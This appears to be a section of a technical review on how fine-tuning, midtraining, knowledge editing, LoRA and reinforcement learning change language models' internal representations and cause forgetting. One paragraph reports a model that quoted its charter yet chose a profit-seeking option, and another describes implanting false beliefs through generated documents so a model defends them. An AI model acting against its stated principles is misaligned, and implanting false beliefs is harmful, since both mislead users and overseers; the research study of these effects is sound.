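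Developers can also prepare a model for fine-tuning by adding a midtraining stage after pretraining, in which they mix specialised data such as code or mathematics with general text. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) trained Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters with and without this stage, then fine-tuned them on several tasks.

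When models were fine-tuned on Python code, the last layer's activity changed less, as measured by CKA, in those that had already seen code in midtraining. This held at all three model sizes for which the comparison is reported. But the fine-tuned models ended up with similar representations whether or not they had gone through midtraining. Midtraining therefore seems to have moved some of the restructuring to an earlier stage, when the data still included general text, rather than removing the need for it.

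Their theory relates this to forgetting. If g and g′ are the gradients of the losses on the pretraining data and on the new data, then

forgetting ≤ −η · Σ (g·g′) + η · L · (J₀ − J*),

where the sum runs over the training steps, η is the learning rate and L limits how quickly g can change. J₀ is the loss on the new data before fine-tuning, and J* is the lowest possible loss. The first term grows when the two gradients conflict, and the second when the model has more left to learn. Midtraining on similar data lowers J₀. This only sets an upper limit on forgetting, and the measured benefits varied. After fine-tuning on Python, midtraining on code reduced the loss on general text from 5.03 to 4.61 in the 410-million-parameter model, but only from 3.075 to 3.070 in the largest.

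The midtraining data has to match the later task. In the largest model, midtraining on code cut the loss on Python from 2.17 to 1.89, while midtraining on mathematics, instructions or general knowledge made no difference. A mixture with 80 per cent code worked best when it started early in pretraining, but did worse than a 10 per cent mixture when it started late.

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied larger models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. In the two models whose weights they compared, midtraining changed more than 90 per cent of the weights by at least 1 per cent. Reinforcement learning afterwards changed only about 5 per cent of them by that much, and CKA between the midtrained and final models stayed above 0.998. Reinforcement learning changed the weights just as little in models that had skipped midtraining, but it largely failed in those models, which scored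 near zero on a hard mathematics test. The small changes after midtraining therefore don't show that midtraining made later restructuring unnecessary.

A small change is therefore a good sign only if the model has also learned the task. Yang and Park's models had mostly learned their training questions, so the amount of change was evidence of how they had learned them. In the models without midtraining, a small change accompanied very little learning.

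The amount and type of pretraining data may matter too. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) finds that, among models of the same design, the main directions of the weight matrices changed less in later training when the model had been pretrained on more data. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) finds that models pretrained on Earth-observation data changed far more in fine-tuning than CLIP and DINO, which learned from ordinary images. Both results concern weights, so they are only indirect evidence about representations.

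Even when a model has the right knowledge, later training may not use it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a model learned the text of a charter during midtraining and then went through reinforcement learning. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still chose the profit-seeking option.

### Probing a model before training

A practitioner can combine these methods into a check that takes much less work than comparing finished models. The practitioner first collects a few hundred examples, each labelled with the distinction the new outputs depend on, then trains a probe to predict that distinction directly. In Yang and Park's experiment, a probe for the cities' coordinates was almost useless. A probe for the angle itself, applied where the model was about to answer, had a correlation of 0.32 with generalisation after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.64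 after fine-tuning with the penalty.

The probe's training and test examples should also have different subjects, as in Mehri and Schütze's work, so that the probe can't succeed by memorising individual cases. If the model will later face combinations that are missing from the training data, the test examples should include some of those combinations.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes a simulation in which a linear probe could read two coordinates almost perfectly from a random network with about 100 units, so the untrained control is needed here too. The paper suggests also predicting the network's activity from the property, to see how much of the activity the property explains. In wider networks, this reverse prediction scored 0.99 for a trained network and about 0.2 for a random one, even though the ordinary probe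 scored close to 1 on both. Keeping only the 16 strongest directions has a similar purpose, since it excludes properties that the model encodes only faintly, but it can also exclude weaker directions that the model relies on, as in OLMo-2.

The second step is to train a copy of the model with the penalty, then test it on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Repeating this at a few penalty strengths helps rule out a penalty that is too strong. The forecasts below are inferences from the two experiments, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

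| Probe score | Trial run with the penalty | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| high | learns the task | redirection, with good generalisation |
| high | fails | the feature exists, but the later layers may not be able to use it |
| low | learns the task | the encoding may be non-linear, or the probe may be at the wrong layer |
| low | fails | restructuring, with poor generalisation from narrow data |

Yang and Park's results indicate roughly how often such checks would fail. They tried to find the 15 good models among the 278 by selecting the best tenth on each measure.

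| Selection method | Models selected | Good models found | Good models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 27 | 1 or 2 | 13 or 14 |
| Lowest pretraining loss | 27 | 2 | 13 |
| Best probe score for the angle | 27 | 7 | 8 |

The probe missed more than half of the good models, and 20 of the 27 it selected were not good. The trial run did better. Accuracy with the penalty separated models that generalised from the others with an AUC of 0.95, so a randomly chosen good model scored higher than a randomly chosen poor one 95 per cent of the time. Suppose this figure applies to the same 15 good models, and that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off midway between the groups would then select about 13 of the 15, but also about 32 poor models, because poor models are much more common.

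These error rates are for predicting generalisation. Neither experiment reports how well a probe predicts the amount of restructuring. Generalisation and restructuring are only loosely linked, so a forecast of restructuring would probably be wrong more often.

A probe seems more reliable for comparing datasets on one model than for comparing models on one dataset. Mehri and Schütze's correlations explain 76 to 85 per cent of the variance between relations. Their relations ranged from easily readable to barely readable, whereas Yang and Park's models had all learned from the same data and differed in ways that were harder to detect. Trial runs therefore seem a better guide than a probe for choosing between similar versions of a model.

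## New facts and entities

A probe can test how well a pretrained model encodes Paris before fine-tuning adds a new fact about the city, but it can't do this for a city absent from the pretraining data, because fine-tuning has to create that encoding first. Fine-tuning may place the new city among the existing ones, so that everything the model can do with those cities also works for the new one. Or it may store the city separately, in a form that only the trained task can use. In either case, training on the new city may also damage what the model already encodes about the others.

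### A hundred invented cities

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. In this setup, which Yang and Park later reused, the models had to infer the map from the answers. There were seven geometric tasks:

- the distance between two cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the angle formed by three cities
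- the area of a triangle of cities
- the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners
- whether a city lies inside such a shape
- whether two lines between cities cross

In models trained on a single task, the angle task arranged the cities in a flat sheet, the compass task in separate clusters and the distance task in long threads. Training on two tasks made the models more alike. CKA was above 0.84 between any two of these models, even when they had no task in common, but as low as 0.48 between single-task models. In a model trained on all seven tasks, a world map was visible along the main axes of variation.

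Park then fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100 invented cities, collectively called Atlantis and located in the Atlantic. Each fine-tuning run used 100,000 questions from one task, all involving at least one invented city, plus some of the original data to limit forgetting. The new cities changed none of the old answers. To see whether the model could use the new cities in the other tasks, Park scored each task from 0 (no better than before fine-tuning) to 1 (as good as with real cities).

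Fine-tuning on angles made the model substantially better at using the invented cities in all the other tasks, while fine-tuning on distances let it use them only for distances. The distance data contained enough information to locate the cities. It included about a thousand distances for each one, and on a flat map, the distances to three known cities that are not in a line fix a location.

Park also fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks. If two datasets don't conflict, a model trained on both should do at least as well on each task as the better of the two single-task runs. The pairs that fell clearly short of this all included the distance task, and in those pairs adding correct information about the new cities made the model worse at using them.

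Park fitted a linear probe for map coordinates on 4,000 real cities and applied it to the invented ones to see where the model represented them. The location errors were nearly ten times larger in runs that included distance than in runs that did not. A model trained on the invented cities from the start of pretraining encoded them as accurately as any others, so their mid-ocean location did not cause the errors. Doubling the model's width did not remove the harm from distance, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause.

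The model also couldn't use the new cities in the other tasks, which suggests that it had stored them separately. The probe result alone could have meant that the new cities had a non-linear encoding. Park proposes that a model can use one shared map to answer questions while gradient descent on a particular task changes something other than that map.

### Low CKA as a warning sign

Park proposes identifying such tasks in advance by training a separate model from scratch on each task and computing CKA between the models. A task whose model has low CKA with the others is "divergent", and fine-tuning on it is less likely to make new entities usable elsewhere. Pairs of tasks with higher CKA did tend to show better transfer from one to the other. This is surprising because the CKA values come from single-task models, while the transfer happened in a model that had learned all seven tasks together.

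The relationship is weak, however, and Park describes it as correlational. There is no evidence that raising a task's CKA would improve transfer. The predictor also depends on a single strongly divergent task, distance. (The crossing task had even lower CKA, but only because a model couldn't learn it alone.) Distance differs from the other tasks in other ways too, such as being the only one that takes just two cities and returns a number, and one example isn't enough to tell which difference matters. Park averaged the fine-tuning results over four seeds, which is few given how much the pretraining seed mattered in Yang and Park's experiment.

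The method would also be hard to apply to a language model, since few practitioners can afford to pretrain one model per task. The more useful lesson is that whether a model integrates a new entity can depend on the kind of question the entity appears in. For example, a model trained on a dataset that mentions new products only in price comparisons might learn the prices without being able to handle the products in any other task.

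### Unknown facts in language models

In language models, most of the evidence concerns damage to old facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first identified which facts were new to their model, PaLM 2-S. They asked it each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if it never gave the right answer. They sorted the known facts by how reliably the model produced them when it always chose its most likely next word. Then they fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

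The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When its accuracy on other questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Until then, the unknown facts did almost no harm, and removing them from the data made little difference. They lowered accuracy later, as the model learned them. The table shows accuracy on test questions whose answers were not in the training data.

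| Facts in the training data | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Reliably known facts, at the peak | Reliably known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model always right before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

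A simple formula accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned),

where both quantities are shares of the whole dataset. If half of a dataset is unknown, the formula gives 40.6 per cent when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4 per cent when it has learned everything. For questions about relations that were not in the training data, the coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0. Learning where obscure places are could therefore make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

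Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8 per cent however long they trained it. Their study used one model and measured only outputs, so it cannot show whether the old facts were gone or just harder to retrieve.

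### Names that resemble known names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduce the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 but argue for a different cause. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. To find out why, they taught the model the countries of many invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

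Adding a million places with realistic names reduced accuracy on old facts by 39 points, while adding up to a million with codes for names reduced it by no more than 4. The two kinds of name should have done similar harm if the model were learning to give baseless answers or running out of room. The researchers then made two intermediate sets of 10,000 new facts each by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of a code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of the new names were to those of real cities.

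| New names | Cosine similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This forecast is one of the few in this area that need only the pretrained model and the new data. Kaplan and colleagues also measured how far the representations of known entities moved at a middle layer. Whether the new names were codes or realistic, cosine similarity to the original representations soon fell by about 0.05 as the model learned the question format. The drop stayed at that level with codes but grew to about 0.11 with realistic names. The overlapping, realistic names therefore changed how the model encodes old entities and not only the readout, although the old facts may still be recoverable.

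The explanation follows the formula that Ramasesh and colleagues used for forgetting. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the dot product of the two representations. With many new facts, these pushes accumulate, and the risk of forgetting an old fact rises as the following ratio falls:

m / (η · √(S/d)).

Here m is the old answer's margin over the next-best answer before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate, d is the number of dimensions, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old name and each new name.

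The formula ranks the four sets correctly but fails if the measured similarities are taken at face value. An average cosine of 0.45 means an average square of at least 0.2, so a million codes would give an S of at least 200,000. For 10,000 realistic names, S cannot exceed 10,000. The codes should therefore have done more harm than the names, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. A likely reason is that part of the similarity is common to almost any input, as with the trace overlap. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula predicts the order.

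Overlap also has benefits, and it may have let Mehri and Schütze's models extend an emblem from Paris to Munich. But it causes damage when the new fact doesn't carry over, as with Bergadena and Milan. Random codes don't disturb old facts, but the experiment did not test whether the model could use what it had learned about the codes in other kinds of question.

### Surprising words that spread

Learning a single text can affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), a model learned a text stating that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. The model then also gave vermilion as a possible colour for polluted water, sand and human skin.

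The researchers wrote 1,320 such texts, 110 around each of 12 keywords, and trained a model on one text at a time during ordinary fine-tuning or continued pretraining. They measured unwanted spread by how many times more likely the keyword became, on average, after unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is".

The keyword's probability in its new context, measured before training, predicted its spread better than seven other measures, including the text's length and the model's overall error on it. The keyword tended to spread when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and hardly spread when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held for each keyword separately, so it was not just a difference between rare and common words. Showing the model a text three times, 20 training steps apart, was enough to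 produce the pattern.

Sun and colleagues tested the link between surprise and spread by rewriting the 48 texts that had caused the most spread. The new versions led up to the surprising word through intermediate ideas, which made it easier to predict. Spread fell by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in the other two models, and the models still learned the original texts. In PaLM 2, discarding the largest 8 per cent of weight changes reduced spread more, by a median of 96 per cent.

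They could not explain why the probability matters. In PaLM 2, spread rose together with learning of the text itself, which would fit the idea that a surprising word needs a larger update and that some of this update carries over to similar contexts. Llama and Gemma did not show this pattern. The measure is also a ratio, so a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but is still very unlikely to appear.

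Spread was much weaker across themes, for example from colours to jobs. This suggests that the model made the word more likely across a whole existing category. If so, unwanted spread is mostly redirection, but Sun and colleagues did not examine representations. Their score also measures something different from Kaplan and colleagues' score. "Greece" might be equally surprising after "Bergadena" and after a random code, yet the harm to old facts differed fivefold.

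### Facts that contradict stored knowledge

None of Park's new cities conflicted with the map. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied new facts that do conflict with a model's existing representations. They trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 entities arranged in rings, such as which entity comes two places clockwise from another. The model's representations formed a ring too. They then changed single facts with ROME, an editing method that calculates a small weight change to replace one answer with another.

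They measured the distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖,

where each D is the table of distances. Suppose four entities lie at the corners of a square. If two neighbours swap places, R is 0.29, although the shape is the same, because each entity now has different neighbours. R also rises when the whole arrangement grows, and doubling the square gives an R of 1.

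The table shows the effect of edits that replaced a correct answer with one that was one to four places away on the ring. The accuracy figures are for facts the editing method was supposed to preserve.

| Distance from old answer to new | Distortion, relative to an edit of one place | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 points |
| 2 | 12 | 66.7 points |
| 3 | 14 | 75.5 points |
| 4 | 15 | 75.4 points |

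Most of the damage appears as the move grows from one place to two. Even edits that corrected a mistake caused a drop of about 22 points on average, so an edit can damage the ring while making the model's knowledge more consistent. Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They made 36 edits to what it knew about the order of the months, moving each answer by one, two or three months. The larger the move, the more the ring of months broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

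A model's representations can change visibly without the model losing ability. In *MetaKE* (2026), three editing methods severely degraded a Llama 3 model over 3,000 successive edits. Another method, AlphaEdit, kept the model much more stable, although its edits also visibly shifted the representations.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, propose a score for how easily an edit will fit:

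editability = kᵀC⁻¹k / μ.

Here k is the activity that the edited subject produces in the layer, C summarises the layer's activity over a large sample of text, and μ is the strength of the penalty for disturbing old knowledge. In several common editing methods, an edit with editability E makes E/(1 + E) of the intended change. If μ is 1 and k has length 1, a subject along a direction where C is 100 has an editability of 0.01, and the edit makes about 1 per cent of the change. Along a direction where C is 1, it makes half. Subjects in heavily used directions are therefore harder to edit without disturbing other facts. The score does not depend on the new answer, so it would be the same whether an edit moved the answer one place around Nishi and colleagues' ring or four.

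Editing formulas differ from ordinary training, and fine-tuning on many documents appears to be less destructive. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The model generally used the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged, and the variety of the documents was an important reason it generalised. AlphaEdit mostly failed when given the same claims.

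More plausible claims took hold more deeply. The researchers taught a smaller Llama model 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained linear probes to separate true from false, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes could not identify the most plausible falsehoods, such as invented recent events, but they could identify most of the others. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had apparently stored the false law without replacing the correct one.

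The probes may have partly detected the style of the generated documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than normal text. Slocum and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring the probes to classify the newly taught true facts as true.

### Signs in a dataset

| Sign | Forecast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims that appear in many kinds of document | integrated with existing knowledge | good for isolated facts (Slocum and colleagues) |
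| New entities that appear in only one kind of question | may be stored apart, depending on the question | one divergent task in small models (Park) |
| Names or codes unlike anything the model knows | little damage, possibly stored apart | good for damage, untested for use in other tasks (Kaplan and colleagues) |
| New names that resemble known ones but need different answers | damage to facts about similar entities | a graded experiment (Kaplan and colleagues) |
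| Key words with a probability below one in a thousand | spread to other questions on the same theme | three model families, cause unknown (Sun and colleagues) |
| Claims that contradict basic knowledge | stored beside the old knowledge after fine-tuning, or damage after direct edits | moderate (Slocum and colleagues; Nishi and colleagues) |

A dataset can show several of these signs at once. For example, a catalogue of new medicines might have names close to those of existing drugs, surprising uses and only one kind of sentence. One can check the first two signs with the pretrained model alone, by comparing its representations of the new names with those of known drugs, using unrelated words as a baseline, and by measuring the probability it assigns to each key word in context.

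Whether the model will integrate the new entities is harder to forecast without training, but a short trial run can give an early indication. The test is to fit a probe on known drugs for a property that the new data implies but doesn't state, such as drug class, and then apply it to the new drugs. If the probe works, the model has encoded the new drugs in the same way as the known ones. If it fails, the model may have stored them separately, and a sensible next step is to add other kinds of questions about the same drugs. The extra questions need testing too, because adding distance questions made the result worse in Park's experiment.

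## Learning rate, duration and training method

Training the same model on the same data can leave its representations intact or gradually destroy part of them, depending on the size and number of training steps and on the training method. The clearest evidence comes from Luo and colleagues' experiments on the two timescales of forgetting, in which behaviour changed early and the encoding behind it decayed much later.

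### A grammar with known rules

Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar so that they could check separately what a model wrote and what it still encoded. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, so the finished sentence has 16 tokens. In the main version, each symbol can expand into any of six pairs, which are synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols, so every valid sentence has only one derivation.

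A transformer with 12.6 million parameters first learned the full grammar. The researchers then deleted three of each symbol's six pairs at every level and continued training on sentences that used only the other three. These sentences contained no new rules, and the loss did not explicitly penalize using a deleted one.

To measure the output, they counted how often the model used deleted rules in the sentences it generated. To measure the encoding, they replaced one pair in a sentence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's final-layer activity for the two versions. If the model still treats the pairs as synonyms, the activity should be nearly the same. They also gave the model a context written with deleted rules and tested whether it could predict a next token that followed the kept rules.

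Early in fine-tuning, the share of deleted rules in the output fell from about half to nearly zero. The encoding stayed almost unchanged for orders of magnitude more steps, and the model still predicted well from contexts with deleted rules. Much later, the encoding of the deleted pairs moved away from that of their synonyms, and those predictions got worse at about the same time.

### Why keeping more rules delays the change in behaviour

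Deleted rules disappeared from the output in order, starting with those closest to the tokens. The time this took at level ℓ was proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three rules kept, the highest level (ℓ = 4) therefore takes about five times as long as the lowest (ℓ = 1). With five, it takes about eleven times as long.

The proposed explanation starts from the first gradient step, which pushes each next-token probability in proportion to the difference between its new and old values. A symbol at level ℓ can lead to the next token through about k^ℓ sequences of kept rules, each ending at an essentially random token. With more sequences, their average gets closer to an even spread over all tokens, and the remaining deviation shrinks with the square root of their number, as it does for the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. The push is therefore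 proportional to 1/k^(ℓ/2), and a weaker push takes longer to change the output.

This derivation assumes fixed features, which Luo and colleagues consider justified only at the lowest level. The formula still describes the full model well at all four levels, though nobody has yet explained why. A linear approximation of the model matched the timing at the lowest level but was too slow at the higher levels, so even the fast change in behaviour involves more than reweighting fixed features. The encoding of the deleted rules nevertheless survives this change.

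### Why the encoding decays later

Once the model stops producing the deleted rules, the average gradient neither preserves nor destroys their encoding. But each batch contains different sentences, so gradients vary randomly around that average. Because Adam rescales its updates, a weight moves by roughly the learning rate η each step even when the gradients are small.

If all the steps go in the same direction, a weight moves a distance of ηt in t steps. If the directions are random, the steps partly cancel and the typical distance is only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

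d/η for a steady push, and (d/η)² for random drift.

Suppose behaviour changes after 1,000 steps and the encoding is lost after 1,000,000. At a third of the learning rate, behaviour changes after 3,000 steps and the encoding is lost after 9,000,000. The same formulas suggest that training three times longer at a third of the learning rate gives the same change in behaviour with 58 per cent of the drift (√3/3 ≈ 0.58).

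Luo and colleagues confirmed both relationships at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. In a second test, they dropped tokens from the loss once the model gave them a far lower probability than its top token. The model's use of deleted rules then stopped falling, but its encoding of them decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can destroy the encoding before random drift does. It multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its strength, so the old weights fade over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100,000 steps with η at 0.0001 and λ at 0.1. A weak pull towards the pretrained weights delayed the loss of the encoding, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run. Neither setting changed how quickly the deleted rules disappeared from the output.

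The experiments also suggest that relearning speed is an imperfect test of whether an encoding is intact. When the researchers retrained the model on the full grammar, it took longer to relearn the deleted rules the more it had been fine-tuned, even while the encoding was intact, because fine-tuning kept lowering the probability of those rules. At the three higher levels, the model still relearned the rules much faster than an untrained network learned them, but it lost most of this advantage once the encoding had decayed. At the lowest level, relearning was always slower than learning from scratch. These results come from a single run.

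### Natural language and code

The gap between the two timescales was much smaller when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their 34-million-parameter model of English and French on English alone. French had largely disappeared from the model's output well before step 100, and its encoding of French began to decay soon after. They detected the decay by comparing the model's representations of French sentences with those of shuffled copies, which became more alike as the model lost the structure of French. After 1,000 steps, the model took almost as long to relearn French as a model trained only on English took to learn it.

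Results were similar for English and Turkish, which share less structure, and for runs without weight decay. The tests of how decay depends on the learning rate used only the artificial grammar, so it is uncertain whether random drift also explains the much faster decay in the bilingual model.

The evidence from larger models is limited. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files converted to a single style of indenting code or formatting text. They report a similar separation only "in limited cases".

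All these datasets narrow the range of things a model already does. When the researchers replaced the rules at one level of the grammar with new ones, the model reverted to the structure below that level, then slowly relearned the rest level by level. Training on data that introduces new structure can therefore proceed differently, so the two timescales are a better guide to suppression than to learning something new.

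### LoRA and intruder dimensions

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts which weight changes are possible. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses

W + (α/r)BA,

where the rank r is the shared inner dimension of B and A, and α scales the addition. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

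Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that even this small addition can introduce strong new directions into the weights. They broke each weight matrix down into singular vectors, the directions along which it acts, ranked by how strongly it amplifies them. After full fine-tuning of LLaMA2-7B, the ten strongest directions in each matrix closely matched directions from pretraining. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions, which the researchers call intruder dimensions, had little similarity to any pretrained direction. Intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but not in a model trained on mathematics with a rank of 2,048.

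Weakening the intruder dimensions after training made the models much better at predicting pretraining text and only slightly worse at the new task. Weakening other directions did not have this effect. Together, these results are good evidence that the intruders cause forgetting. LoRA nevertheless usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both methods were equally accurate on the new task, though it forgot more with some values of α and the learning rate. The runs that generalised best had the fewest intruders. Models that learned several tasks in sequence accumulated intruders and tended to forget more of the earlier tasks.

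An intruder dimension may be a mix of old directions rather than a new feature. A direction that mixes 4,096 old directions in equal parts has a cosine similarity of only 0.016 with each of them. The finding also concerns weights, so it is only indirect evidence about representations.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. *RL's Razor* used each method to train Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and reinforcement learning did much less damage to the model's other abilities. The paper also compared how the original and trained models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, using trained models with similar accuracy on the new task. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning,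 measured with a variant of CKA that considers only each input's nearest neighbours.

They attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's answers, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(y) ln(p₀(y)/p(y)),

where p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong answer C with a probability of 0.4. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever correct answers the model already produces, and might change the probabilities to 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. The KL divergence is then 1.18. Supervised fine-tuning on data that always answers B might give 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, with a KL divergence of 2.63. Both models are now right 99 per cent of the time, but the second has moved much further.

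In a small image classifier trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Changes in hidden activity accounted for 52 to 55 per cent, and changes in weights for 34 to 58 per cent. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning of the classifier caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose correct labels that kept the KL divergence as low as possible, which suggests that the choice of answers matters more than the training algorithm. But the KL divergence can only be measured once training has begun, so it is more useful for monitoring a run than for forecasting it.

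Two small studies from 2026 raise doubts about KL divergence as a general explanation of forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports two runs whose outputs drifted by almost the same amount, on a measure other than KL, but which retained 83 and 95 per cent of earlier performance. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model trained by reinforcement learning had a larger KL divergence than a supervised one but forgot less.

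Rojas Nunez and colleagues also searched Qwen2.5-3B for the attention heads it uses to answer science questions. The search selected 297 heads in the original model, about half of the total. The supervised model still used 52 per cent of these, and the one trained by reinforcement learning used 68 per cent. Because each search selected about half of all heads, random selections of the same sizes would include 46 and 51 per cent of the original set, respectively. The supervised figure is therefore close to chance, which could reflect heavy reorganisation or an unreliable search. The reinforcement learning also started from the supervised model, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of the two methods.

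### How much of the difference is the learning rate?

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, across several datasets and model families. Lowering the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning reduced the forgetting, but the model then did worse on the new task than one trained with reinforcement learning, even with more passes through the data.

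Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute this in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They repeated that study's worst case of forgetting, in which Llama-3.1-8B learned general-knowledge questions. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched the gain from reinforcement learning and caused essentially no loss elsewhere. When Qwen2.5-7B learned to use tools, lowering the learning rate and batch size lowered the score on the new task by about 1 point but prevented more than 9 points of loss on the old ones.

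Their main experiments compare supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, which also trains on the model's own answers. The model writes an answer, then learns to imitate the probabilities given by a slowly updated copy of itself that has seen the correct example. The table gives changes in accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points.

| Task | Method | Settings chosen for | Gain on new task | Loss on old abilities |
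|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | supervised | new task only | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Science | supervised | both | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Science | self-distillation | both | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Bar exam | supervised | both | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | self-distillation | both | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The bar exam is the exception to their argument. With the loss on old abilities limited to 3 points, supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 points on the exam, while self-distillation gained 18.5. Training on the model's own answers still seems to help on some tasks. A single bad setting is also unlikely to explain the results of *RL's Razor*, which compared the best runs from a range of learning rates and batch sizes, though on a smaller model.

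Joshi and colleagues measured most of the losses in tasks where the model writes freely, such as coding, while multiple-choice scores were more stable. This would fit a loss of access to knowledge, as in spurious forgetting, but they did not examine representations. Neither the distance the weights had moved nor the training loss distinguished the harmful runs from the others. Practitioners therefore have to test old abilities directly, though testing a few may be enough. Checking only general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as checking all nine abilities.

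The source of the answers also matters within supervised fine-tuning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on answers written by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as Qwen3-32B. On one difficult science test outside the training data, the supervised Qwen model scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

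Reinforcement learning can also cause substantial forgetting over a series of tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained an image-and-text model on five recent reasoning tasks, one after another. Average accuracy fell from 59.3 per cent just after each task to 48.5 per cent at the end of the series with a standard form of reinforcement learning, and from 62.8 to 40.3 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. A penalty on the KL divergence did not reliably help across model sizes, because developers usually calculate it on the current task, while forgetting depends on how answers to earlier tasks change. Penalising changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks worked better. It gave a final accuracy of 67.3 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for the best method without it.

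### Replay and the timing of new data

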